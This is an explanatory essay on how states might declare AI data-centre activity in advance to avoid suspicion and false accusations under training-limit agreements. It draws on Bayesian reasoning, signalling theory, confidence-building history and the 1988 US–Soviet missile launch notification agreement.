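# Declaring AI activities in advance to forestall suspicion and false accusations

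## What does declaring AI activity in advance mean, and whom is it meant to reassure?

Declaring AI activity in advance means that a state tells other states what its large computing sites are for, or what they are about to do, before anyone asks. The practice matters most among states that have agreed to limit AI development, because forbidden work and ordinary work run on the same machines. Suppose two rivals have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, and a satellite photographs a new site in one of the two countries. The images show long windowless halls, rows of cooling units, and a substation that can deliver 200 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized city. Officials in the other country can't tell from the photographs whether the site is training a forbidden model or answering questions for millions of customers. If they wait, the training may finish within three months. If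 they publicly accuse the other country and are wrong, they may wreck the agreement.

### What a data centre shows from outside

A data centre is a building that houses computers, and one built for AI may hold a hundred thousand specialised chips or more. Training is the computation that produces a new model or further develops an existing one. The chips pass huge amounts of data through the model and adjust its internal numbers slightly at each step. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions, as happens when somebody types a question into a chatbot. Many of the same chips can also simulate weather or protein folding.

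The usual measure of a training run is its total of FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total is a simple product:

training FLOP = number of chips × maximum speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a workload uses, and 40 per cent is a reasonable guess for large training runs. Nvidia's H100, the basis for a common unit of computing capacity called the H100-equivalent, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. It draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. A 200-megawatt site could therefore run about 140,000 H100s, and ninety days of training at 40 per cent utilisation would come to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 40 times the 10^25 threshold that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 set for models with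 possible "systemic risk".

An outsider can estimate the power supply from the substation and the cooling, but very few of the other factors in the calculation. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same substation could support much more computing capacity than the H100 figure suggests. Half the halls may also be empty. Even an exact chip count would not settle the main question of whether the chips are being used for training, since all 140,000 could spend the ninety days on inference alone.

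Computing power is the easiest part of AI to watch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas large-scale development needs physical equipment that outsiders can detect and count. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The computation used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, which makes training sites harder to hide. Outsiders can thus learn that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but not what it does.

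Closer measurement would help somewhat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that readings of power draw may allow "workload classification", which means using the pattern of the load to tell development from deployment. This is plausible, because a big training run keeps thousands of chips working in step, while demand for inference tends to rise and fall with the customers' day. But readings of that quality come from meters inside the building, which may belong to the state under suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that states controlling data centres might blur the distinction between training and inference, and that a violator could split one large run across several smaller sites that each look innocent. The same paper finds that limits on the bandwidth between chips are harder to fake than other coarse measurements,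 but it lists numerous drawbacks to them.

A report of AI activity can also mislead without anyone cheating. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model produces many trial answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model based on the scores. Producing those answers is technically inference, so a meter could accurately report inference while the model is being trained.

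### Mistaken and pretextual accusations

The officials with the satellite photograph might make a false accusation by honest mistake, because they believe it. Such mistakes have been common in international crises. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recalls the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. It later identified the plane correctly, but the crew kept to the first reading. A commander on a nearby ship had correctly concluded that the plane was civilian, but he said nothing because he trusted the Aegis more than his own judgment.

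A pretextual accusation is a charge made for another purpose by a state that does not believe it or does not care whether it is true. The accuser may want to leave the agreement, excuse a training run of its own, or gather support for sanctions. Better information can correct a mistaken accusation, but it will not sway a state whose accusation never depended on the evidence.

AI leaves room for both suspicion and false accusations. In a follow-up article, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) observe that possessing the technology does not predict how its owner intends to use it. They add that lying is easier when a technology provides "scant evidence of planned wrongdoing", and easier still when no rules exist under which other states could name and shame the liar. They are describing a state that lies about its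 own plans, but the same lack of evidence also helps a state that lies about its neighbour's plans.

In real cases, motives will usually be mixed. Shoker and colleagues (2023) count existing hostility and the cherry-picking of evidence among the causes of the Vincennes disaster, though nobody supposes that the crew acted in bad faith. Officials who already want to leave an agreement will find an ambiguous photograph more convincing as evidence of a violation than officials who want to keep it. This complicates the design of a declaration system, because the same document has to work on people whose motives are mixed and perhaps unclear even to themselves.

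It also has to work on three different audiences.

The worried rival, a state that fears a violation but would be relieved to find none, is the easiest to help. A declaration gives it an innocent explanation before it concludes that there has been a violation, along with a location, size, purpose and date to check.

A declaration cannot reassure a hostile accuser. It might make a false charge harder to sustain, if the charge now has to contradict a detailed public statement. But any figure in the declaration may later prove wrong, and the error might then help the accuser. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, looks at the forms that members of the Biological Weapons Convention file about their laboratories and research programmes. Few states file them, and those that do are inconsistent. Some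 forms contain errors because officials ran short of time or two agencies failed to coordinate, with no violation involved. Others conflict with what is publicly known about a country's work in biology. Puscas concludes that such faults can weaken trust in the whole process, whose purpose is to remove doubts. She does not discuss pretexts, but an accuser looking for one could easily use these faults.

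Declarations are also meant to reassure the third states that judge between accuser and accused, including allies, neutral governments, and countries whose votes or export licences would decide whether a penalty hurts. Most of them did not take the photograph and cannot check it, so they have to decide whom to believe. The date of an explanation matters a good deal to them, because a purpose declared in March is harder to dismiss as an excuse for something alleged in June. They are the only audience a declaration might persuade when the accuser is acting in bad faith.

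A state could offer its explanations through three devices:

- An agreed harmless category is a class of activity that the parties accept beforehand as no ground for suspicion. Ordinary weather forecasting is a likely candidate.
- An advance notice is a message sent before a specific event so that nobody misreads it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to send such notices of missile launches, and the AI counterpart would announce a large training run.
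- A register is a standing list of declared facilities, here data centres, which the states that own or host them keep up to date.

### How confidence-building measures reached AI

All three devices are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, steps that reduce mistrust between states without limiting their forces or programmes. Puscas traces the modern practice to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules for naval encounters, including notice of exercises. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states made voluntary commitments to exchange information about major military activities, notify one another of them and allow observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made such measures verifiable through on-site inspections, and the Vienna Document of 1990 kept the inspections and added yearly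 exchanges of military information. Puscas also includes some measures that do impose limits, such as caps on the number of very large exercises, but notes that multilateral forums have adopted these less often.

In August 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, published the proceedings of a workshop on such measures for AI, with contributors from Anthropic, Microsoft and several research centres. Shoker and colleagues argue there that voluntary measures suit a fast-moving technology because states can start small, add detail as they learn and drop what fails. The workshop listed six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, documents describing a model's abilities and limits, labels for AI-made content, joint exercises that include attempts to make models misbehave, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

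The workshop's list does not include notices of training runs or registers of data centres. The participants were mostly thinking about what finished models might do in a crisis, such as a forged video of a president or a misread command, and much less about what a rival might infer from a data centre. They also acknowledged that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that expose their capabilities. A channel may also go unused, as in February 2023, when China's military declined a hotline call from the US defence secretary during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. The 2024 article by the workshop's organisers comes closer to declarations by proposing a "data exchange" modelled on Cold War practice, but the data would be test results for models.

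At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR gathered delegates from all the UN's regional groups and had them score ten suggested measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. The most acceptable measure, at 3.7, was a public commitment by states without a national AI strategy to draw one up. Talks between armed forces about scenarios that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact. A new international forum on AI safety scored 2.8 for acceptability, and a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI scored lowest, at 2.5. The results on legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons bear more directly on declarations. Delegates gave 3.3 to paying for other countries' training in how to conduct these reviews, but only 3.0 to publishing how their own reviews work.

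These are averages from one meeting, and Puscas calls them illustrative. None of the ten measures involved declaring a training run or a data centre, so the survey doesn't show how governments would have scored that. Still, support was strongest for measures that required little of governments and weaker for those that involved disclosure or a new institution. That is not encouraging for a register of data centres, which would involve disclosure and very probably need an institution to keep it.

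The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes a system in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The Board judges this technically feasible but doesn't address the politics. It also insists that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification, and it expects resistance because even a site's location or capacity might reveal strategically valuable information.

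No treaty limiting AI training is in force as of early December 2026, so the AI side of the subject consists of proposals, domestic rules and early diplomacy. The Board mentions laws and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China under which developers report on their systems and undergo audits, but these cover companies' duties to regulators and not states' duties to one another.

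Diplomacy between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, picked up in the autumn of 2026 but did not reach the question of training limits. China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after a summit in Washington, the governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety and Donald Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global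 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US treasury secretary told CNBC that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle concerns how armed forces use AI and would not oblige either country to explain a 200-megawatt building to the other.

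## How does a declaration change what others should believe?

A declaration does not let a rival see inside a building, but it can change the odds that the rival should put on a violation. How far the odds move depends mostly on how often honest and dishonest owners make declarations. The tool for working this out is Bayes' rule, named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman of the eighteenth century. It takes the probability of a claim before some piece of evidence arrives, called the prior, and gives the probability afterwards, called the posterior. For data centres the rule comes down to counting:

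chance that a site is violating, given the evidence = violating sites that show the evidence ÷ all sites that show the evidence

### One hundred sites

Suppose satellites have found 100 large AI sites in countries that have agreed to limit training, and 2 are being used for forbidden training. Every owner is supposed to declare its site through its government. Owners fail to declare 5 per cent of the innocent sites, perhaps because a ministry missed a deadline, and 90 per cent of the violating ones, because violators would rather stay silent than make a false declaration.

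On average, then, 93.1 of the 98 innocent sites will be on the declared list and 4.9 will not. Of the 2 violating sites, 0.2 will be on the list and 1.8 will not. The list has 93.3 sites in all, so a declared site's chance of being a violator is 0.2 ÷ 93.3, or about 0.2 per cent, down from 2 per cent. For an undeclared site, the chance is 1.8 ÷ 6.7, or about 27 per cent.

That is a big jump in suspicion, but nearly three in four undeclared sites are still innocent, so a government that publicly accused the owner of every undeclared site would usually be wrong. It would do much better to use the list to decide where to inspect. Inspecting only the six or seven undeclared sites would, on average, reach 90 per cent of the violators.

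The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that a declared site is violating | Chance that an undeclared site is violating |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent owners omit 5%, violators 90% | 0.2% | 27% |
| Innocent owners omit 1%, violators 90% | 0.2% | 65% |
| Innocent owners and violators both omit 5% | 2% | 2% |

In the original case, a violator is 18 times as likely as an innocent owner to stay silent (90 per cent against 5 per cent). The odds of a violation start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and silence multiplies them by 18, giving 18 to 49, which is a probability of 27 per cent. If better paperwork cuts innocent omissions to 1 per cent, the multiplier becomes 90 and the odds become 90 to 49, or about 65 per cent. Better paperwork therefore makes silence more suspicious, but it hardly changes the probability of a violation at declared sites, which was already low.

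The conclusion also depends on the prior. A neutral government might start from 2 per cent, and a nervous rival from 20 per cent. If both accept the original omission rates, the rival should put an undeclared site's chance of violating at 82 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the neutral government. Both can reason correctly from the same missing declaration and still disagree about what to do. For a declared site, the rival's figure falls to 2.6 per cent. But a government that is already certain of a violation will not change its estimate, because Bayes' rule leaves a prior of 100 per cent unchanged.

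The last row of the table is the worrying one, because when violators declare as often as everyone else, outsiders learn nothing from a declaration or from its absence. Violators can do the same calculation. If declared sites escape attention, the obvious move for a violator is to declare the forbidden site as something harmless, such as a weather centre.

### When words alone are enough

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it does not in itself leave the sender worse off. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when a listener should believe such a message, using the example of a job applicant called Sally. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, the employer can believe what she says about it, because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better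 and poor performance is hard to spot, Sally will want that job and claim to be able whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A state with a suspicious data centre is in the second position. Its government wants the rival to believe the site is innocent, whether it serves chatbot users or trains a forbidden model.

Still, the two governments are not complete enemies, because both stand to lose if a mistaken accusation wrecks an agreement on AI. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk achieves no more than meaningless noise would, according to lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed the case where interests overlap without matching. They found that the informed party will report only a range within which the truth lies, and that the reports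 are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose a site's capacity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 megawatts. Its government wants a rival to believe the site is 20 megawatts smaller than it is, which would calm the rival without making the country look weak. The rival would learn nothing from an exact figure, because the government would subtract 20 megawatts from the truth, the rival would add them back, and the government would then subtract more. But suppose the government can report only "below 140" or "above 140", and the rival guesses the middle of the reported range, 70 or 170. A government with a 150-megawatt site wants the rival to believe 130, which is closer to 170 than to 70, so it truthfully reports "above 140". A government with a 130-megawatt site wants the rival to believe 110, which is closer to 70, so it truthfully reports "below 140".

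With this much temptation to understate, a declaration that nobody can check can credibly distinguish at most two size ranges. If the government wanted to understate by 50 megawatts or more, even two ranges would not be credible. So there is a case for asking states to declare size in broad bands when nobody can check the figures. Bands don't help show whether a site is violating, though, because a violator gains from being thought innocent and has no reason to claim anything less than full innocence.

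A listener may ignore honest talk even when it would serve both sides. Farrell and Rabin note that treating cheap talk as noise is always consistent with rationality, and that if the listener does so, the speaker may as well talk nonsense. They find this absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They say real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed.

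### What makes a false declaration costly

If words cannot separate honest states from violators, a signal that costs violators more might. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works this out for education. Less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will skip school if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive workers will attend if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, so the employer can then tell the groups apart by their schooling. If schooling cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer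 would learn nothing.

Filling in a form costs a violator about as much as it costs anybody else. The difference has to come from the risk of exposure. Let B be what a state gains when others believe its declaration, and L what it loses if they conclude that it lied. Let p be the chance that they catch a liar, and q the chance that they wrongly condemn an honest state over a mistake. Honest states will declare and violators will not if

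q × L < B < p × L

If inspectors catch 30 per cent of false declarations and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of honest ones, the loss from being condemned must be at least 3.3 times the benefit of declaring to deter lying, but less than about 20 times the benefit or honest states will be afraid to declare. If inspectors were no more likely to condemn a false declaration than an honest one, no penalty could deter lying without also deterring honest declarations, so harsher punishment is a poor substitute for better checking.

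The formula assumes that honest states and violators gain the same from being believed, which may be badly wrong for AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that a promise reassures only if even an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it expected to gain. Otherwise, such a government can feign restraint until it has the advantage, then break the promise. Similarly, leaders hiding a forbidden training run may consider sanctions or embarrassment trivial if they expect the new model to give them a decisive military lead. Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or its growing power. An honest declaration may therefore be out of date within months, which is a reason to ask for regular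 updates.

There must also be a real chance that a false declaration will be exposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways of checking on large-scale AI computing. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence work. According to the paper, states could probably evade the technical methods until substantial further research has been done. The methods that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Until the technical methods improve, a state that files a false declaration risks exposure mainly by its own engineers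 and foreign spies.

A false declaration may be riskier for a violator than it looks, because hiding a hostile policy behind friendly words takes work. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) use a formal model in *Costly Concealment* to argue that a consistently cooperative public story can therefore reassure others, even when the state makes no sacrifice to prove its sincerity. A violator that falsely declares a weather centre has to keep its chip orders, hiring and published forecasts consistent with that story for years, whereas one that declares nothing has no story to maintain. The argument is weaker for a forbidden three-month run inside an otherwise genuine commercial site, where most of the cover story is true.

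### The accuser who already knows the answer

All of this assumes that the listener wants to know whether the site is in violation, but a state making a pretextual accusation doesn't. UNIDIR (2019) found a similar limit in the consultative bodies set up under US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties. These bodies settled many technical questions and sometimes gave governments a chance to resolve more serious disputes, but they worked best when both governments wanted to avoid a political fight.

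Third states can treat an accusation as evidence. Suppose a neutral government starts from the 2 per cent prior and hears an accusation from a careful rival that would accuse 80 per cent of violators and only 4 per cent of innocent owners. Its estimate of the chance of a violation should rise to 29 per cent. If the accuser would make the charge 80 per cent of the time whether or not there was a violation, the estimate should stay at 2 per cent. Neutral governments often don't know which kind of accuser they are listening to.

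A declaration can help others find out whether an accusation is true, because neutral governments or inspectors can check a charge that contradicts a declared location, capacity or purpose. The accuser then also risks being exposed, so a state with a weak case may keep quiet, and states that still accuse deserve more attention.

Honest accusers can have good reasons to withhold their evidence. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an article on nuclear intelligence, argues that states often want to reveal what they know about others' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. So a refusal to publish evidence does not show that an accuser is dishonest, and a dishonest accuser can give the same excuse. The article's remedy is an international organisation that can analyse secret intelligence and act on it without spreading it. Such a body could compare the intelligence with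 the declaration and tell other governments whether the two conflict.

### From "what is this site?" to "what have you left out?"

A hostile accuser can more easily claim that a detailed declaration is incomplete than contradict its contents. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared building, but to establish completeness they would have to rule out a hidden site anywhere in the country, which no single visit can do.

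Bayes' rule shows why imperfect searches can't prove that a country has no hidden site. Suppose neutral governments think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has one, and a search that would find such a site 80 per cent of the time finds nothing. The chance falls to about 2 per cent, then to about 0.4 per cent if a second, independent search of the same quality also finds nothing. It never reaches zero, so an accuser can always say that the inspectors looked in the wrong place. The United States made this kind of charge against Iraq's weapons declaration of December 2002. Governments that want to resist such charges need to decide in advance how much certainty is enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90 per cent confidence as an example of what a verifier might accept.

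The same paper distinguishes two ways an AI declaration can be incomplete. It can omit a computing cluster, or it can omit work done on a declared one. An accuser could therefore accept that a state has listed every building and still allege that it used one of them at night for a forbidden run. A violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the paper judges the whole system by its weakest check. An accuser who wants a charge that is hard to refute would presumably exploit the same weakness.

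The paper suggests that officials could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with an inspection, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That is reasonable if innocent states rarely refuse, but they may refuse fairly often, because access to a data centre might expose model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are among a company's most valuable secrets. A hostile accuser could exploit this by asking for more and more access until the state refuses. The paper's graduated responses to ambiguous evidence are a partial safeguard. A verifier would first ask for clarification, and only later move to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns of computing clusters or partial penalties.

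It may also be possible to test whether a declaration is complete without searching a whole country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes installing secure devices in the data centres that train the most powerful models, to produce verified reports of training runs. Other states could then check whether every publicly available model matches a reported run. If all of them do, the paper infers that a large secret run is unlikely. This inference is sound only if developers release what they train. It provides little evidence about models that an army or a company keeps for its own use, which a suspicious rival would worry about most.

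### Do confidence-building measures build confidence?

In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), Marie-France Desjardins argued that confidence-building measures had been oversold. In her view, they require as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states and can fail in the same ways, but achieve far less. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, cites her complaint that specialists had begun to relabel all kinds of ordinary contact between states as confidence-building. Desjardins thought the emphasis had moved from military security to cooperation, possibly at the expense of security. Governments run a similar risk with AI if they spend years negotiating a declaration form and treat it as a substitute for inspections.

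Fisher observes that nobody has clearly shown that the measures taken in Cold War Europe contributed to the improvement in East–West relations. They may have changed how each side saw the other, helped along a change that had already begun, or made no difference. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, is more negative about the European rules on military exercises. Exercises remained a point of conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union, and Hughes finds little sign that the rules gave either side confidence in the other's good intentions.

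Others judge the same history more favorably. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, calls the measures essential to better East–West relations but concedes that they were secondary to formal arms control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004) credits them with "a real part in easing tension". These are informed opinions, but they don't answer Fisher's question about cause, because the end of the Cold War is a single case with many causes.

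A more modest claim is easier to defend. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes these measures as a diplomatic tool for preventing escalation and keeping communication open, especially when trust is low. By that standard, it matters little whether rivals come to like each other. In the example of the hundred sites, a rival could cut its estimate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent without believing in anyone's goodwill, as long as it believed that liars ran a serious risk of being caught.

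Fisher's point about preconditions is harder to answer. States adopt these measures when both already see some benefit in limited cooperation and their leaders are strong enough to defend an agreement at home. This fits Crawford and Sobel's result that messages carry more information when interests are closer, and it suggests that declarations will work worst between the rivals who most need them. But the rivals' interests need not be very close. Fisher quotes the Middle East specialists Ariel Levite and Emily Landau, who point out that such measures have always emerged amid profound distrust. In Cold War Europe, the fear that a conflict could escalate to nuclear war made some cooperation urgent despite continuing hostility. The leading AI powers would need a comparably strong fear, either of the technology or of a war that starts because one side misinterprets the other's data centre.

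## Did advance notice of missile launches prevent false alarms?

American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s feared a war that began with a mistake about what the other side was doing. A test missile looks much like an attacking one to an early-warning satellite in the first minutes of flight, and a government that thinks it is under attack may have less than half an hour to respond. On 31 May 1988 the two countries agreed to tell each other about every launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least a day ahead. Washington and Moscow still do this 38 years later, although most of their other nuclear arms agreements have lapsed. Nobody can prove that a notice ever stopped a false alarm, but no other scheme has such a long record of rivals explaining a suspicious act before the other side sees it.

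### What the 1988 agreement requires

The agreement has six short articles. The Federation of American Scientists hosts the full text as *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988). Article I requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), in any direction. The notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.

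Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the planned launch date. If bad weather delays a launch from Monday to Wednesday, or the air force cancels it, nobody has to send a correction.

Under Article III, a state must name the launch area for a launch from land. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a quarter of an ocean, or a body of water such as a sea or bay, presumably to avoid helping the other navy find the submarine. For either kind of launch, it must give coordinates for the impact area, either as boundary points or as the centre and radius of a circle, but it may make the area as large as it likes.

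Article IV provides for consultations on how the agreement is working, and Article V does not change duties under other agreements. Article VI sets no end date and lets either side withdraw on 12 months' written notice.

The agreement doesn't require a state to give the type of missile, the number of warheads, the hour of launch or the purpose, or to report after the launch. It doesn't cover cruise missiles or shorter-range ballistic missiles. It provides for no inspectors, sets no limit on the number of launches, and has no procedure for disputes apart from the consultations. It also doesn't use the word "test", so a notice is not a promise that the launch is harmless.

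Earlier agreements had covered only some launches, according to the commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required notice only if a missile would leave the launching state's territory in the direction of the other country. A Soviet launch from western Russia to Kamchatka, in the far east, therefore needed no notice. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft about dangerous areas, but the warnings didn't have to explain the danger. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have covered more ICBM launches but no launches of submarine missiles, and it never came into force.

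The 1971 agreement has one duty that the 1988 agreement lacks. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of launch notices for the Pacific Forum research institute, reports that each side must also tell the other immediately about certain unexplained missile or nuclear incidents. Advance notice can't cover accidents because they aren't planned.

In 1989 the two governments added an agreement that requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of a major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers, but only for one exercise a year. An exercise resembles an AI training run more than a launch does, since it lasts longer and involves a lot of activity that outsiders could misread.

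The launch agreement nearly became part of a much bigger treaty. President Reagan proposed advance notice of all long-range launches in 1982, and negotiators wrote the requirement into the draft of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). In May 1988, with START still unfinished, the two sides took the requirement out and signed it as a separate agreement within weeks. START and its successor, New START, have both since expired, and the notice requirement might well have expired too if it had stayed in START.

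### How a notice reaches the other side

Notices travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the countries agreed to set up in 1987. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, staff at the American centre are on duty around the clock, translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies that need them. Staff at both centres test the line every two hours. The messages follow agreed formats and count as approved in advance, so no minister has to make a phone call.

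Suppose the US Air Force plans to launch an ICBM from California towards the Marshall Islands on 10 June. By 9 June at the latest, the Washington centre sends Moscow the date, the launch area and the coordinates of the planned impact area in the Pacific. The Moscow centre must then pass this information to the officers who watch Russia's warning satellites and radars. If those officers see a launch from California on 11 June, it matches the launch area in the notice and falls within the four days the notice covers. After a few minutes of tracking, they can also estimate where the missile will land. If it headed north over the Arctic, they would see straight away that it did not match the notice.

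The centres handle many messages, though few concern launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, under the launch agreement and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By its tenth anniversary, the centre had sent and received 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements, and New START alone later produced more than 25,000. In 2022 the American centre sent and received a total of 2,073 New START messages. The published figures don't count messages under the 1988 agreement separately, so they don't show how many launches the two sides announced. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also concede that a large number of messages is not in itself evidence of lower risk.

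The risk reduction centre's line has also been useful for messages that no treaty required. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". A channel is more likely to work in an emergency if it carries routine messages every day.

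### The Norwegian rocket

The best-known failure of a launch notice came on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a large research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from northern Norway. Russian officers mistook it for an American attack with submarine-launched missiles. The Norwegians had followed the usual procedure and notified the Russian foreign ministry in advance. For unknown reasons, the notice never reached the defence ministry, so the crews at the warning radars did not know about the launch.

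Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. They write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and that he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" that let leaders authorise a strike. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time.

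Sceptics think the danger was much smaller. A single rocket would be an odd way to start a nuclear war, and relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good at the time. Yeltsin was also under heavy criticism for the war in Chechnya and may have enjoyed looking in command. There is little public evidence of what he and his generals said to each other, so the question may never be settled. The sceptics are probably right that Yeltsin was unlikely to order a strike, but the purpose of advance notice is to spare a president from having to consider a research rocket in those minutes at all.

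The 1988 agreement did not fail here, because Norway is not a party to it and the rocket was not a strategic missile. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the warning would have got through if Norway had sent it to the Russian risk reduction centre. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry and the message would not have had to pass between ministries. But nobody can be sure, because nobody knows where the original notice went astray.

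Reliable notices also make a missing one more alarming, just as better paperwork made the undeclared data centres more suspicious. A radar crew that receives notices for 99 of the 100 foreign launches it sees in a year will worry much more about the one that came without notice.

Notices also cannot help with launches that never happened. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to escalate the alert. If a launch agreement had been in force, the absence of a notice would have ruled out a test, but Petrov would still have had to decide whether the alert was a computer fault or an attack.

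### Attempts to go further

After the Norwegian scare, the United States and Russia agreed in June 2000 to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock, sharing what their countries' warning systems detected. The center would have dealt with false detections, which advance notices do not address. An officer who saw five missiles on a screen could have asked a colleague from the other country whether they were real.

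A second agreement, in December 2000, would have extended notices to all space launches and to many shorter-range missiles. It also required a report within 48 hours after each launch, so a confirmation would have followed every notice.

Neither plan went into operation. Alberque and colleagues describe disputes over funding, taxes and legal liability, but missile defence was the bigger obstacle. The new Bush administration prioritised it over the joint plans, and Russia refused to give the expanded notices while the United States kept working on missile defence with NATO. Talks resumed under President Obama but ended after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The modest 1988 agreement continued throughout.

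The main schemes differ considerably in what they cover and how much warning they require:

| Scheme | What requires a notice | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Launches that leave national territory towards the other country | None stated |
| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | All ICBM and SLBM launches | 24 hours |
| US–Soviet exercises agreement, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers a year | 14 days |
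| US–Russian expanded notices, 2000 (never in operation) | Ballistic missiles that travel over 500 km and climb above 500 km, and all space launches | 24 hours |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | None stated |
| India–Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, with exceptions | 72 hours |

The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary political commitment, open to all UN members, meant to make launch notices a worldwide practice. States that join agree to announce the general class of missile or rocket, the planned launch period, the launch area and the direction. They also agree to exchange annual statements about their missile and space programmes. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined.

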